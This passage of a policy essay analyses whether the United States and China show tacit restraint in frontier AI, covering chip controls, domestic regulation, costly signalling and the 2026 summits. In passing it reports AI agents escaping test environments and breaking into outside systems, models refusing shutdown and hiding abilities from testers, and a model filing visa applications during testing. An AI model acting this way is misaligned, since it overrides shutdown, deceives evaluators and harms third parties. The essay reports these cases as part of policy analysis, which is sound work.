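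Fudan University gives reasons other than restraint for China's refusal of the chips. Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Beijing worry about tampering and backdoors. Beijing also did not want its AI industry to depend on chips that Washington could cut off, and its own chipmakers were expanding. If a China that was holding back would refuse such an offer 80% of the time, and one that only wanted independence would refuse 60% of the time, the refusal raises an initial 20% probability that China is holding back to 25%.

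According to a report that KIberblick cites, Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. China's reluctance therefore seems to have been about importing American chips on American terms, not about using them to train large models.

Idle compute would be better evidence of restraint. If China had gathered enough chips for a frontier training run and then left them unused, a shortage could not explain why the run hadn't happened. American intelligence might notice, because idle chips give off less heat than chips in use. But chips can also sit idle because they are scattered among small sites, or because nobody nearby has a use for them. Rosa & Roubini report that Beijing has set minimum levels of use for data centres and is exploring a state-run cloud to pool their capacity, which suggests that it regards idle chips as waste. A national pool would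 also make it easier to concentrate chips on one large project.

China already regulates AI at home, but a rule is little evidence of restraint if it only keeps weak companies out of the market. A rule that holds back the strongest companies is better evidence. For example, if Beijing stopped Moonshot or Alibaba from publishing a finished model, a chip shortage could not explain the decision, because the company would already have done the training.

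The same is true of limits on what people do with AI. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, suggests that the two countries explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI, and identify kinds of infrastructure to protect. A model that attacks a water company can run on a few chips, so if China stopped such attacks, a lack of compute could not plausibly be the reason. A clear fall in attacks would be closer to the 69% case than to the 22% one. But a fall would be hard to detect, since hackers such as Volt Typhoon are good at hiding. It would also be evidence of restraint only in cyberattacks, because China could stop using AI against power grids and still train the largest models it could.

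Another sign is whether China rushes to build very large data centres, which it could do without American chips. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that if Beijing came to see AI as a matter of survival, it could build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could, because it is better at adding power supply. It adds that China had not yet fully mobilised its industry for AI, and that this is a reason to seek a deal soon. The lack of mobilisation is weak evidence of restraint, because such a site would be of little use without chips to fill it. A sudden rush to build one would be much stronger evidence that China is not holding back.

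### How an American slowdown looks from Beijing

Chinese analysts have the same problem when an American company holds a model back. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave only selected institutions access to Mythos, a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software, which gave them time to fix their systems. In Beijing this could easily have looked like keeping a weapon, since Anthropic still had the model, some American organisations could use it to protect themselves, and Chinese companies had to wait. China Books Review's *Before parity* recommended that Washington not rush to exploit this advantage, but also predicted pressure for stricter chip controls to delay a Chinese equivalent. A Chinese official reading it might have taken only the prediction seriously.

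The essay also proposed that whenever a new model clearly surpassed the rest, its country would give others time to strengthen their defences. Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model ever took the lead. China would give up nothing immediately by making that promise while it was behind, so Washington would not learn whether Beijing meant it until the United States had lost its lead.

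Events at OpenAI later in the year are no easier to interpret. After its AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, the company paused work and cancelled a release. Several American technology leaders, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, called for a slower pace. Beijing might see this as genuine alarm about a danger both countries share. It might equally conclude that OpenAI had lost control of its product and had no choice but to pause.

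Parrack's case for pacing, meaning running AI research below full speed, gives Beijing a further reason for suspicion. He argues that the United States can pace because it leads in compute. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore cut its research compute by about 70% and still keep up. He suggests that the United States could instead use twice as much compute for research as China, extend its lead, and use the rest for safety and security. Beijing would find it hard to distinguish this kind of restraint from an American effort that was comfortably ahead.

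American companies could also slow down because they ran out of electricity, or because falling share prices made investors unwilling to pay for data centres. By the arithmetic above, a slowdown in those conditions should hardly change Beijing's opinion of American intentions. Chinese analysts would at least have more evidence to work with, since large American companies publish their accounts and disputes over power lines are usually public. Beijing's worse mistake would be to match a forced slowdown because it looked like an offer, since American companies would probably speed up again once they had money and power.

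### Do the controls hide restraint, or make it possible?

Critics think the controls leave China little reason to hold back. American officials can attribute a Chinese slowdown to the shortage rather than to restraint, and many would not ease the controls in return because they want to keep China behind whatever it does. After the May summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to a country that might copy it and leap ahead. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay argued that American policy was blocking progress on international AI safety, since no set of rules can work without China's government and companies. Xiao advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or restrictions just before talks. Washington announced its remote-access rule in the same week as the November summit.

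The controls may also make Chinese AI harder to monitor. Analysts can trace Nvidia chips through sales records, and a data centre in Malaysia is easier to inspect than one in Inner Mongolia. If the controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei chips at home, Washington loses some of this evidence. Chinese engineers have also learned to do more with each chip because chips are scarce, so the size of a data centre is a poorer guide to the models it can produce.

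Supporters reply that restraint is less risky for the United States when China has fewer chips. As in Gan's model, a follower with less compute would take longer to secretly overtake a leader that has paused, so Washington would have more time to discover cheating. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that a large lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. The company has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, but Emery-Xu and colleagues give the argument some independent support by finding that rivals who know they are far apart have less reason to neglect safety.

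China could benefit too, if a more secure United States raced less hard. But Beijing would have to accept second place, which by Fearon's reasoning would give it more reason to cheat. China Books Review took nearly the opposite view from Anthropic, arguing that a credible conversation about control would have to wait until China had comparable models, as serious nuclear talks had waited for the Soviet Union to catch up.

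It is also uncertain how long any such advantage would last. Brundage and Werner thought the controls had slowed China but would only delay its development of very powerful AI. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that the gap in chips will widen, with the best American ones going from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by 2027. Washington's changes of policy make prediction harder, since it banned the H20 and then offered the H200 within a year.

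Both sides of this argument can be right. The controls make it safer for the United States to go slowly, but they also make it almost impossible for China to prove that it is going slowly by choice, at least in training large models. Washington could ease the second problem by offering some chips without the revenue share and the detour for testing, then watching what Chinese companies did with them. If they trained bigger models, that would suggest the controls had been holding them back, but Washington would also have helped a rival catch up.

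The US Treasury might be able to trade chips for Chinese restraint, because it has a role in both the chip controls and the talks with China. It wrote the remote-access rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and its secretary, Bessent, was due to represent the United States in the AI dialogue. He has described the purpose of those talks as keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and has not offered to relax the controls in return for Chinese limits.

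## Do parallel domestic rules amount to coordination?

China and the United States both regulate AI at home, and by late 2026 some of their measures looked alike. For example, both encourage companies to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. These similarities alone don't show that tacit restraint has begun, because two governments can adopt similar rules for separate reasons, and a rule about what the public may use can leave companies free to build whatever they like.

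### What China requires

Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess and register any service that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), providers must show that their models uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, respect individuals' rights and are adequately transparent and reliable. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) explains that the early rules aimed to stop AI from disrupting the government's control of online information. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how officials keep the regulations general and leave definitions and compliance methods to technical standards.

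Later rules deal with particular uses. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, has punished apps that broke these rules, including ByteDance's Jianying and Jimeng AI. In April 2026, five agencies issued rules for companion chatbots. The rules took effect on 15 July and make providers liable if they do not comply. The law firm Latham & Watkins says they respond to emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users.

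The privacy association IAPP points out that the existing rules gave little guidance on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In September 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a plan for managing the risks from agents in its much broader *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee wrote that AI was starting to improve itself, and that people should watch for the risk that its development could escape their control. It described models that had refused to shut down, hidden their abilities from testers, or broken out of test environments into real systems. It also called for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks.

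This is a noticeable change from about a year earlier, when a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #24*). But TC260 also called innovation the "first priority", and its framework is guidance with no penalties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the previous version was not binding but might preview future standards and regulations.

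### What the United States requires

The main binding US laws on frontier models are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The company largely writes its own rules, and California can fine it up to $1 million for a violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company this size.

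New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

Federal policy relies mostly on voluntary promises. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a review in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order does not let the government approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

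Ten days later, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the government used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against sensitive questions about hacking and biology. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. The government can therefore keep a model off the market even without a licensing law.

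Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding", on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its message as "police yourselves". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing but originally had no deadlines. In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, accepted some deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire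 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Congress could make some of this compulsory. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before deployment. According to Apollo Research, both the bill and California's law cover loss of control. But Congress has not passed any of the frontier AI bills before it, and any still pending when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

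| Measure | What it covers | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China:** registration and testing | AI services for the Chinese public | Internet regulator | Regulators can order changes or suspend the service |
| **China:** labelling | AI-generated text, images, sound and video | Internet regulator | Penalties for the app or provider |
| **China:** companion chatbots | Emotional dependency and harm to vulnerable users | Five agencies | Provider is liable |
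| **China:** Framework 3.0 | Agents, loss of control, catastrophic risks | Nobody | Nothing |
| **California:** SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from the largest models | The company, then the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York:** RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| **US:** June 2026 order | Review before release | Federal agencies, if the company agrees | Nothing |
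| **US:** White House Accord | Safety teams, controls, audits | Outside auditors and the company's board | Nothing |
| **US:** AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Testing before deployment | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day |

### Do the rules limit building or only release?

Nearly all the binding rules apply when a company offers a model to somebody, and few affect how it builds one. China's 2023 measures exempt companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* is therefore too generous when it credits them with establishing government oversight of frontier AI development. A draft of the companion rules had a similar gap. It left out companies' in-house use and products for overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion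 addiction?*

The American rules mostly work the same way. The federal review starts once a company has a model to show. If a company replaces its models every six months, a 30-day wait cuts the time it has to sell each one by a sixth. During the wait, its researchers can still use the model and work on the next one.

California's law goes a little further by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally and send summaries to the state. A company that let an unreleased model take over its research might therefore have to report the risk, but would not have to stop. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take safety measures before training began, including being able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

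The voluntary measures cover more of the development process. TC260's framework has guidelines for researchers who design models, and the technical controls under the White House Accord could cover training. But each American company will set its own controls, and neither document limits the size of a training run or the use of AI to automate research. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have officials study options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation, although its immediate requirements concern deployment.

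The two countries' approaches overlap only narrowly. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* calls testing before deployment the strongest point of agreement. Its Chinese example is a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, that recommends testing for extreme risks before release. This framework is not a government regulation, and the American review is voluntary. The binding rules in the two countries cover quite different dangers, since China's were written to address public opinion and consumer harm and California's to address disasters.

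### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the two countries should build on what each is willing to do alone. He calls this "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce the risks of its own AI because it considered this essential to its national security, whatever the other did, and any binding agreements would be a bonus.

The two governments would still talk, partly to help each other make AI safer. American researchers have more experience testing for dangerous abilities, while Chinese officials know more about regulating AI in practice. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build better models, so Sheehan would weigh each exchange's safety benefits against the capabilities it might give a rival. He thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2%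 more capable.

Talking would also show each government what the other was doing about safety. Sheehan expects leaders who lack that information to assume that the other side is racing recklessly. Officials could learn from the talks without believing every promise they heard. He argues that a long technical discussion often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, though this does not guarantee that it will act.

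Sheehan does not want the talks to become a trade of Chinese safety measures for American chips. He argues that safety takes sustained effort, and that a government that adopts safety measures only as a concession will carry them out half-heartedly. If Chinese officials are only interested in such a deal, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

This argument is convincing for testing, where a bored team could run every required test and still miss the danger. It is less convincing for limits that a rival can verify by counting. The Soviet Union could dismantle a missile launcher without being enthusiastic about arms control, and most of the successful Cold War exchanges were conditional.

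MacCarthy and Schonander write that under Sheehan's approach, neither country would adopt tests or restrain AI development only because the other agreed to do so. They offer as a model the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control of nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each would have kept to it anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander contrast this approach with that of Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development in return for modest limits on American capabilities.

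A little algebra shows what is at stake. Suppose a limit costs a country *c* and brings it a benefit *a* even if its rival does nothing. If the rival keeps the same limit, the country gains a further *b*. It will adopt the limit alone when

a ≥ c.

If a is smaller than c, the country will hold back only if this persuades its rival to do the same, and only when

a + b ≥ c.

Suppose the American or Chinese government puts the drawbacks of testing its own models at 5, and those of slowing its largest training runs also at 5. If it gains 6 from testing, it will test whatever the other government does. If it gains only 2 from slowing its training runs, it will not slow them alone. It might do so if a matching slowdown by the other country were worth another 4, since the total gain would then be 6. Safety in parallel therefore produces the tests but not the slowdown, which requires tacit restraint.

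Talks could still turn some conditional limits into unconditional ones. A government that learned of a new danger might raise its estimate of a, and a cheaper way to test models would lower c.

### Same conduct, different reasons

Competition law has long dealt with a similar problem. When several companies raise their prices together, a court has to decide whether they agreed to do it. Petrol stations may all raise prices because oil has become more expensive, or because one station tried a higher price and the others saw that customers still came. Or each may raise its price only because it expects the rest to follow. The prices would look the same in all three cases.

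In US antitrust law, parallel conduct does not by itself prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had independent reasons to stay in its own territory.

In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Court did infer an agreement. A Texas cinema chain had written to eight film distributors, asking them to make other cinemas charge a minimum price for certain films. Each letter named all eight, so every distributor knew the others had received the same request. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business, but all of them could profit if they complied together. They largely did what the chain asked.

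The comparison with states is imperfect, because competition law tests for an agreement and tacit restraint involves none. The corporate behaviour most like tacit restraint is what economists call tacit collusion, in which companies hold prices up simply by watching each other, and this can be legal in the US. The useful part of the legal test is the question about self-interest, which is whether a company would have done the same if it had expected its rivals not to.

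For AI rules, the possible answers are:

| | Independent response | Imitation | Conditional restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a country adopts the rule | It sees the same danger as its rival | It sees that its rival's rule works | It expects its rival to hold back too |
| What it does if its rival never adopts the rule | Adopts it anyway | Adopts something else, or nothing | Does not adopt it, or soon drops it |
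| What it does if its rival repeals the rule | Keeps it | Probably keeps it | Suspends or repeals it |

Imitation is common and can be useful. Sheehan says that China's AI policy community readily adapts good ideas from the United States, and he wants Americans to do the same. Just Security suggests that Americans could learn from China's companion rules. If Congress copied those rules, more Americans might be safer, but Beijing would gain no influence over what American companies build.

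It is sometimes hard to tell whether one developer is imitating another. In September 2026, five months after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai may have copied Anthropic's caution or reached the same conclusion independently. It may also have lacked the chips to serve everyone at once.

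### What would show that a rule is conditional

The clearest evidence of coordination would be a rule that depends on the other country's restraint. In 1985 Congress banned certain anti-satellite tests for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. No Chinese or American AI rule in force seems to include such a condition.

A rule might also be conditional if its burden on a country outweighed what the country could hope to gain alone. China's labelling and companion rules don't meet this test, because Beijing has obvious domestic reasons to want them. The companion draft's exemption for overseas products also suggests that its rules aren't conditional, since a government offering restraint to a rival would probably restrict the products that could harm that rival's citizens.

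Timing can also help distinguish coordination from parallel domestic rules. A step that is conditional on a rival's restraint should follow the rival's step, or an invitation to match one, and no domestic event should explain it better. Most of the recent American measures, however, followed domestic events that do explain them better. The White House task force that oversees the Accord took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander trace even the revival of US–China talks to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos.

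American accidents may also have influenced Beijing. TC260's description of models breaking out of tests to attack real systems closely resembles what happened at OpenAI. If American failures made Chinese officials more cautious, the two countries were responding to the same danger. Learning from the other's accidents may be more valuable than a promise, but it gives neither country a way to punish the other for abandoning restraint.

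The most informative test of coordination is what happens when one country drops a rule. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. China did not relax its own rules in response. It began enforcing labelling that September and added the companion rules the following year. This suggests that the Chinese rules did not depend on the American one. But it is a weak test of restraint on frontier models, because Biden's order mainly required reports and China had no matching limit to abandon.

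California and New York are unlikely to be part of any bargain. Neither state conducts foreign policy, and neither can offer or threaten to repeal its AI laws in negotiations with Beijing. Those laws may still reassure Chinese officials that American companies are under some oversight, although Congress could override the laws.

### Does competition push both countries to deregulate?

A gloomier account is that the two countries do respond to each other, but by removing safeguards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. If each government treats its rival's progress as a reason to regulate less, both end up in more danger. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that giving up oversight would not make even the winner safer.

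At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law.

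Abiri disputes three assumptions behind this policy, including that a lead will last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This narrowing weakens the case for sacrificing safety to gain a few months, but test scores can converge while the gap in chips grows, and some forecasts predict that it will grow.

He also rejects the idea that regulation must slow innovation. China's experience supports this view, since Sheehan finds that the country introduced the world's most extensive AI rules without dramatically slowing its companies. But those rules mainly govern services offered to the public. They provide little evidence about how a limit on training or automated research would affect innovation, because such a limit would be designed to slow companies down.

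The last assumption is that moving faster improves national security. Abiri argues that weaker oversight instead helps hackers, makes biological weapons easier to build and increases the risk of losing control of advanced AI. If he is right, more safety rules would pass the a ≥ c test than governments realise, and each country should adopt them without waiting for the other. He and Sheehan agree on this point and differ mainly over whether governments are likely to see their interests that way.

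Recent decisions partly support each of them. Deregulation explains Trump's first months in office well, but PPC Land points out that he created his own safety review 17 months after revoking Biden's order. He then restricted access to an American company's best models and pressed six companies to hire auditors. China added rules throughout the same period. TC260 complained about foreign export controls, but it listed them as a risk to the supply of chips and software, not as a reason to deregulate.

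Both governments, however, have resisted limits on building AI. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would require Chinese cooperation. China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering", and Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to any slowdown at the summit later that month, and that Trump still intended to outpace China. This outcome closely matches Abiri's prediction.

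Beijing may have answered as it did partly because of who was asking. Amodei had also described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments, which was unlikely to appeal to the Chinese foreign ministry. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal say in setting standards. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), an analyst at the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Neither comment rules out Beijing accepting a limit it had helped to design, but no such limit was under discussion.

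If Americans who oppose limits because China would not keep them are sincere, a verifiable Chinese limit on training should change their minds. Chinese rules on public AI services have been stricter than federal American ones since 2023. Washington did not match them, but this does not prove bad faith, because those rules gave the United States little protection. A Chinese limit on building frontier models would be a much fairer test, but Beijing has not offered one.

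## Which signals of AI restraint are worth believing?

American and Chinese leaders have made several joint statements about AI since 2024, but none commits either country to slow down. Since a government cannot know its rival's intentions, it can judge a promise of restraint by what the rival gave up to make it and what the rival would lose by breaking it.

Talk alone often fails because a government that plans to cheat has every reason to sound like one that does not. Suppose Beijing told Washington that it would not fully automate AI research. Beijing would give up nothing by saying so, and Washington would struggle to catch a lie, so the statement should barely change American beliefs.

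A costly signal is an act that a state would be unlikely to take unless it meant what the act conveys. The act has to hurt a government that plans to cheat more than it hurts an honest one. A large loss alone is not enough, because a determined cheat may be willing to accept it.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

In 1997 Fearon distinguished costs that a state pays at once from costs that it pays only if it goes back on its word. The political scientist Kai Quek expanded this to four kinds in 2021, and Andrew Imbrie and colleagues applied them to AI in 2023. The kinds differ in when the state pays and whether the cost depends on what it does later:

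| | The state pays whatever it does later | The final cost depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **It pays now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **It pays later** | Instalment costs | Tying hands |

Tying hands means making a promise that would be damaging to break. A president might announce on television that no American company will let AI run its own research without human approval. The president loses no credibility by keeping the promise, but would be embarrassed at home and abroad if it were broken.

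A state cannot recover a sunk cost. Fearon's example was mobilising troops in a crisis, and an AI equivalent would be demolishing a half-built data centre.

Instalment costs are paid in the future. Quek's example was a nuclear base in an ally's territory, which its owner must keep paying to maintain. A government could similarly set up a large AI safety institute and fund it every year.

A state pays reducible costs up front but can recover some of the money later. Quek's example was bomb shelters, which are expensive to build but reduce a country's losses if it carries out a threat to fight. Patell and Guest adapt the idea to restraint. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

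Many real acts combine several kinds of signal. Demolishing a data centre costs any government money, but one that secretly plans to race also loses computing power it needs. Demolition is therefore a better signal of restraint than wasting the same sum. It would be a poor signal if the site had no electricity supply and would have stood empty anyway.

### A promise not to use the power

Patell and Guest use "restraint" in a narrower sense than tacit restraint on frontier AI. They mean that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling", even if it could easily do so. A country could be fully restrained in this sense while building AI as fast as possible. The purpose is to discourage China or another rival from attacking first out of fear, and they argue that this restraint would be in America's own interest.

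A promise of restraint is hard to believe because both power and aims can shift. After a power shift, a loss that looks large today may look trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer and stronger. In a type shift, the government's aims change, because voters choose a new president or because the same president becomes more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

The model shows how much the power shift matters. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival does not know whether that state is restrained or aggressive. The rival sees the state's signal and decides whether to attack. If it does not, the state gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

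Suppose a war would cost the United States and China 20 each, and dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive America but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained America would pay up to 20 in sunk costs to avoid the war. An aggressive America would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and gain dominance as well. An aggressive America would therefore match anything a restrained one would spend on reassurance, so China would learn nothing from the spending. Instalment costs fail as a signal for the same reason.

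Tying hands can work in this example if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100. If the penalty were 30, an aggressive America would make the promise, wait for its advantage, break the promise and come out 70 ahead. At 100 or more, it would gain nothing by breaking the promise. China still would not know which kind of America it faced, but it would be safe either way.

Embarrassment alone is unlikely to deter a state from breaking a promise of restraint. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries normally punish a cheat in later dealings, but they might have little leverage over a state that had become much more powerful than they were. A deposit of chips held abroad would not depend on anyone's disapproval, but it would have to be enormous, and an aggressive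 America might take it back by force.

Public promises from Xi are also harder to make credible, because he faces no opposition party or free press that could punish him for breaking them. Patell and Guest leave open how their ideas would apply to other countries.

### Why an uncertain rival is easier to reassure

Reassurance is hardest when China is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. But Beijing may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy China's independence. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts reduce how much reassurance Washington must provide. Washington only has to keep Beijing's fear below the point where attacking looks better than waiting.

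Suppose again that China rates the harm from war at 20 and the harm from being trampled at 100. It would attack if it put the chance of being trampled above 20%. If China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, Washington would have to persuade it that the chance of America misusing that advantage was below 20%. But if China saw a 50% chance that a decisive advantage was possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would gain one if it was possible, it would put the chance of an American advantage at 25%. China would then hold off as long as it put the chance of misuse below 80%.

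Beijing might also expect any advantage to be temporary. In that case, American promises would have to hold only until China caught up.

This argument's weakness is that the doubts may fade as AI improves. If the overall chance of an American advantage rose from 25% to 72%, the chance of misuse would have to fall below about 28%. Reassurance that was enough one year could be far too little a few years later, even if American intentions stayed the same.

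### What Washington could offer

Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough but that several together might be. Some would work through the AI systems themselves. Developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that set out how their models should behave. A more ambitious version would guarantee that American models refuse to help with trampling, but nobody yet knows how to make models refuse reliably. Hardware that prevents particular abilities may be several years away.

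Such a guarantee would also be very hard to check. China would need to know that none of America's known systems could or would help attack it, and that America had no secret ones. It would need to know, too, that a safe system would not help build an unsafe successor or invent a weapon that worked without AI.

Other measures concern who decides. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes and insist on being consulted before a first strike. The wording of any consultation requirement would matter. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. That definition could exclude an AI-enabled attack, which might use no soldiers and end within hours.

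The most speculative proposals would punish or prevent a breach automatically. Weapons could have built-in locks that open only after an enemy attack, or American military data centres could lose power if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic punishment. Once a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Patell and Guest admit the United States is very unlikely to give up so much control today. Either side could also try to fool the sensors.

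Reassurance can backfire as well. If the Pentagon announced special rules for AI-designed weapons, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

The measures would do little to establish tacit restraint on building AI. If the United States wrote sovereignty into its models, China might worry less about how Washington would use them, but it would have no new reason to think that American companies were slowing down.

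### What the two governments have said

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this position in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so it gave up nothing. The statement was a bigger step for China, which had not made it jointly with the United States before, but neither government could verify that the other was complying.

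Fudan University (2026) credits Trump's May 2026 meeting with Xi in Beijing with bringing AI into a more practical framework for strategic dialogue. American and Chinese officials announced new channels for consultation, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the channels' promise as uncertain.

Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several hostile steps that Washington took around the same time. It sanctioned Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil and three Chinese firms whose satellite images had helped Iran strike American forces. Beijing told companies to ignore the refinery sanctions. By the logic of costly signals, these steps were better evidence of American priorities than friendly words in Beijing, because they put the relationship at risk.

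At the Washington summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed on the AI dialogue and the incident channel but on no limits. Each is supposed to use the channel to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, although ABC News said the Chinese statement about it gave few details.

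The first session of the dialogue took place shortly before the summit, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry announced agreement on several trade issues but, on AI, said only that the session had happened. The next session was due in November. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted the two sides to reach a common view of major risks such as runaway AI agents. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent mentioned no results from the dialogue in his television interview after the Shenzhen summit, and neither did the official Chinese account of the meeting.

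### Did they agree on the same thing in Shenzhen?

The main AI result of the November summit was the understanding on military AI, but the public evidence for it comes from the American side. Describing the understanding in his interview, AsiaOne reported, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version would let AI act autonomously in smaller operations. He also mentioned other safeguards without giving details.

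In the official Chinese account, Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military operations and presents the point as Xi's own view, not as an agreement between the presidents. He may have said more in private. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

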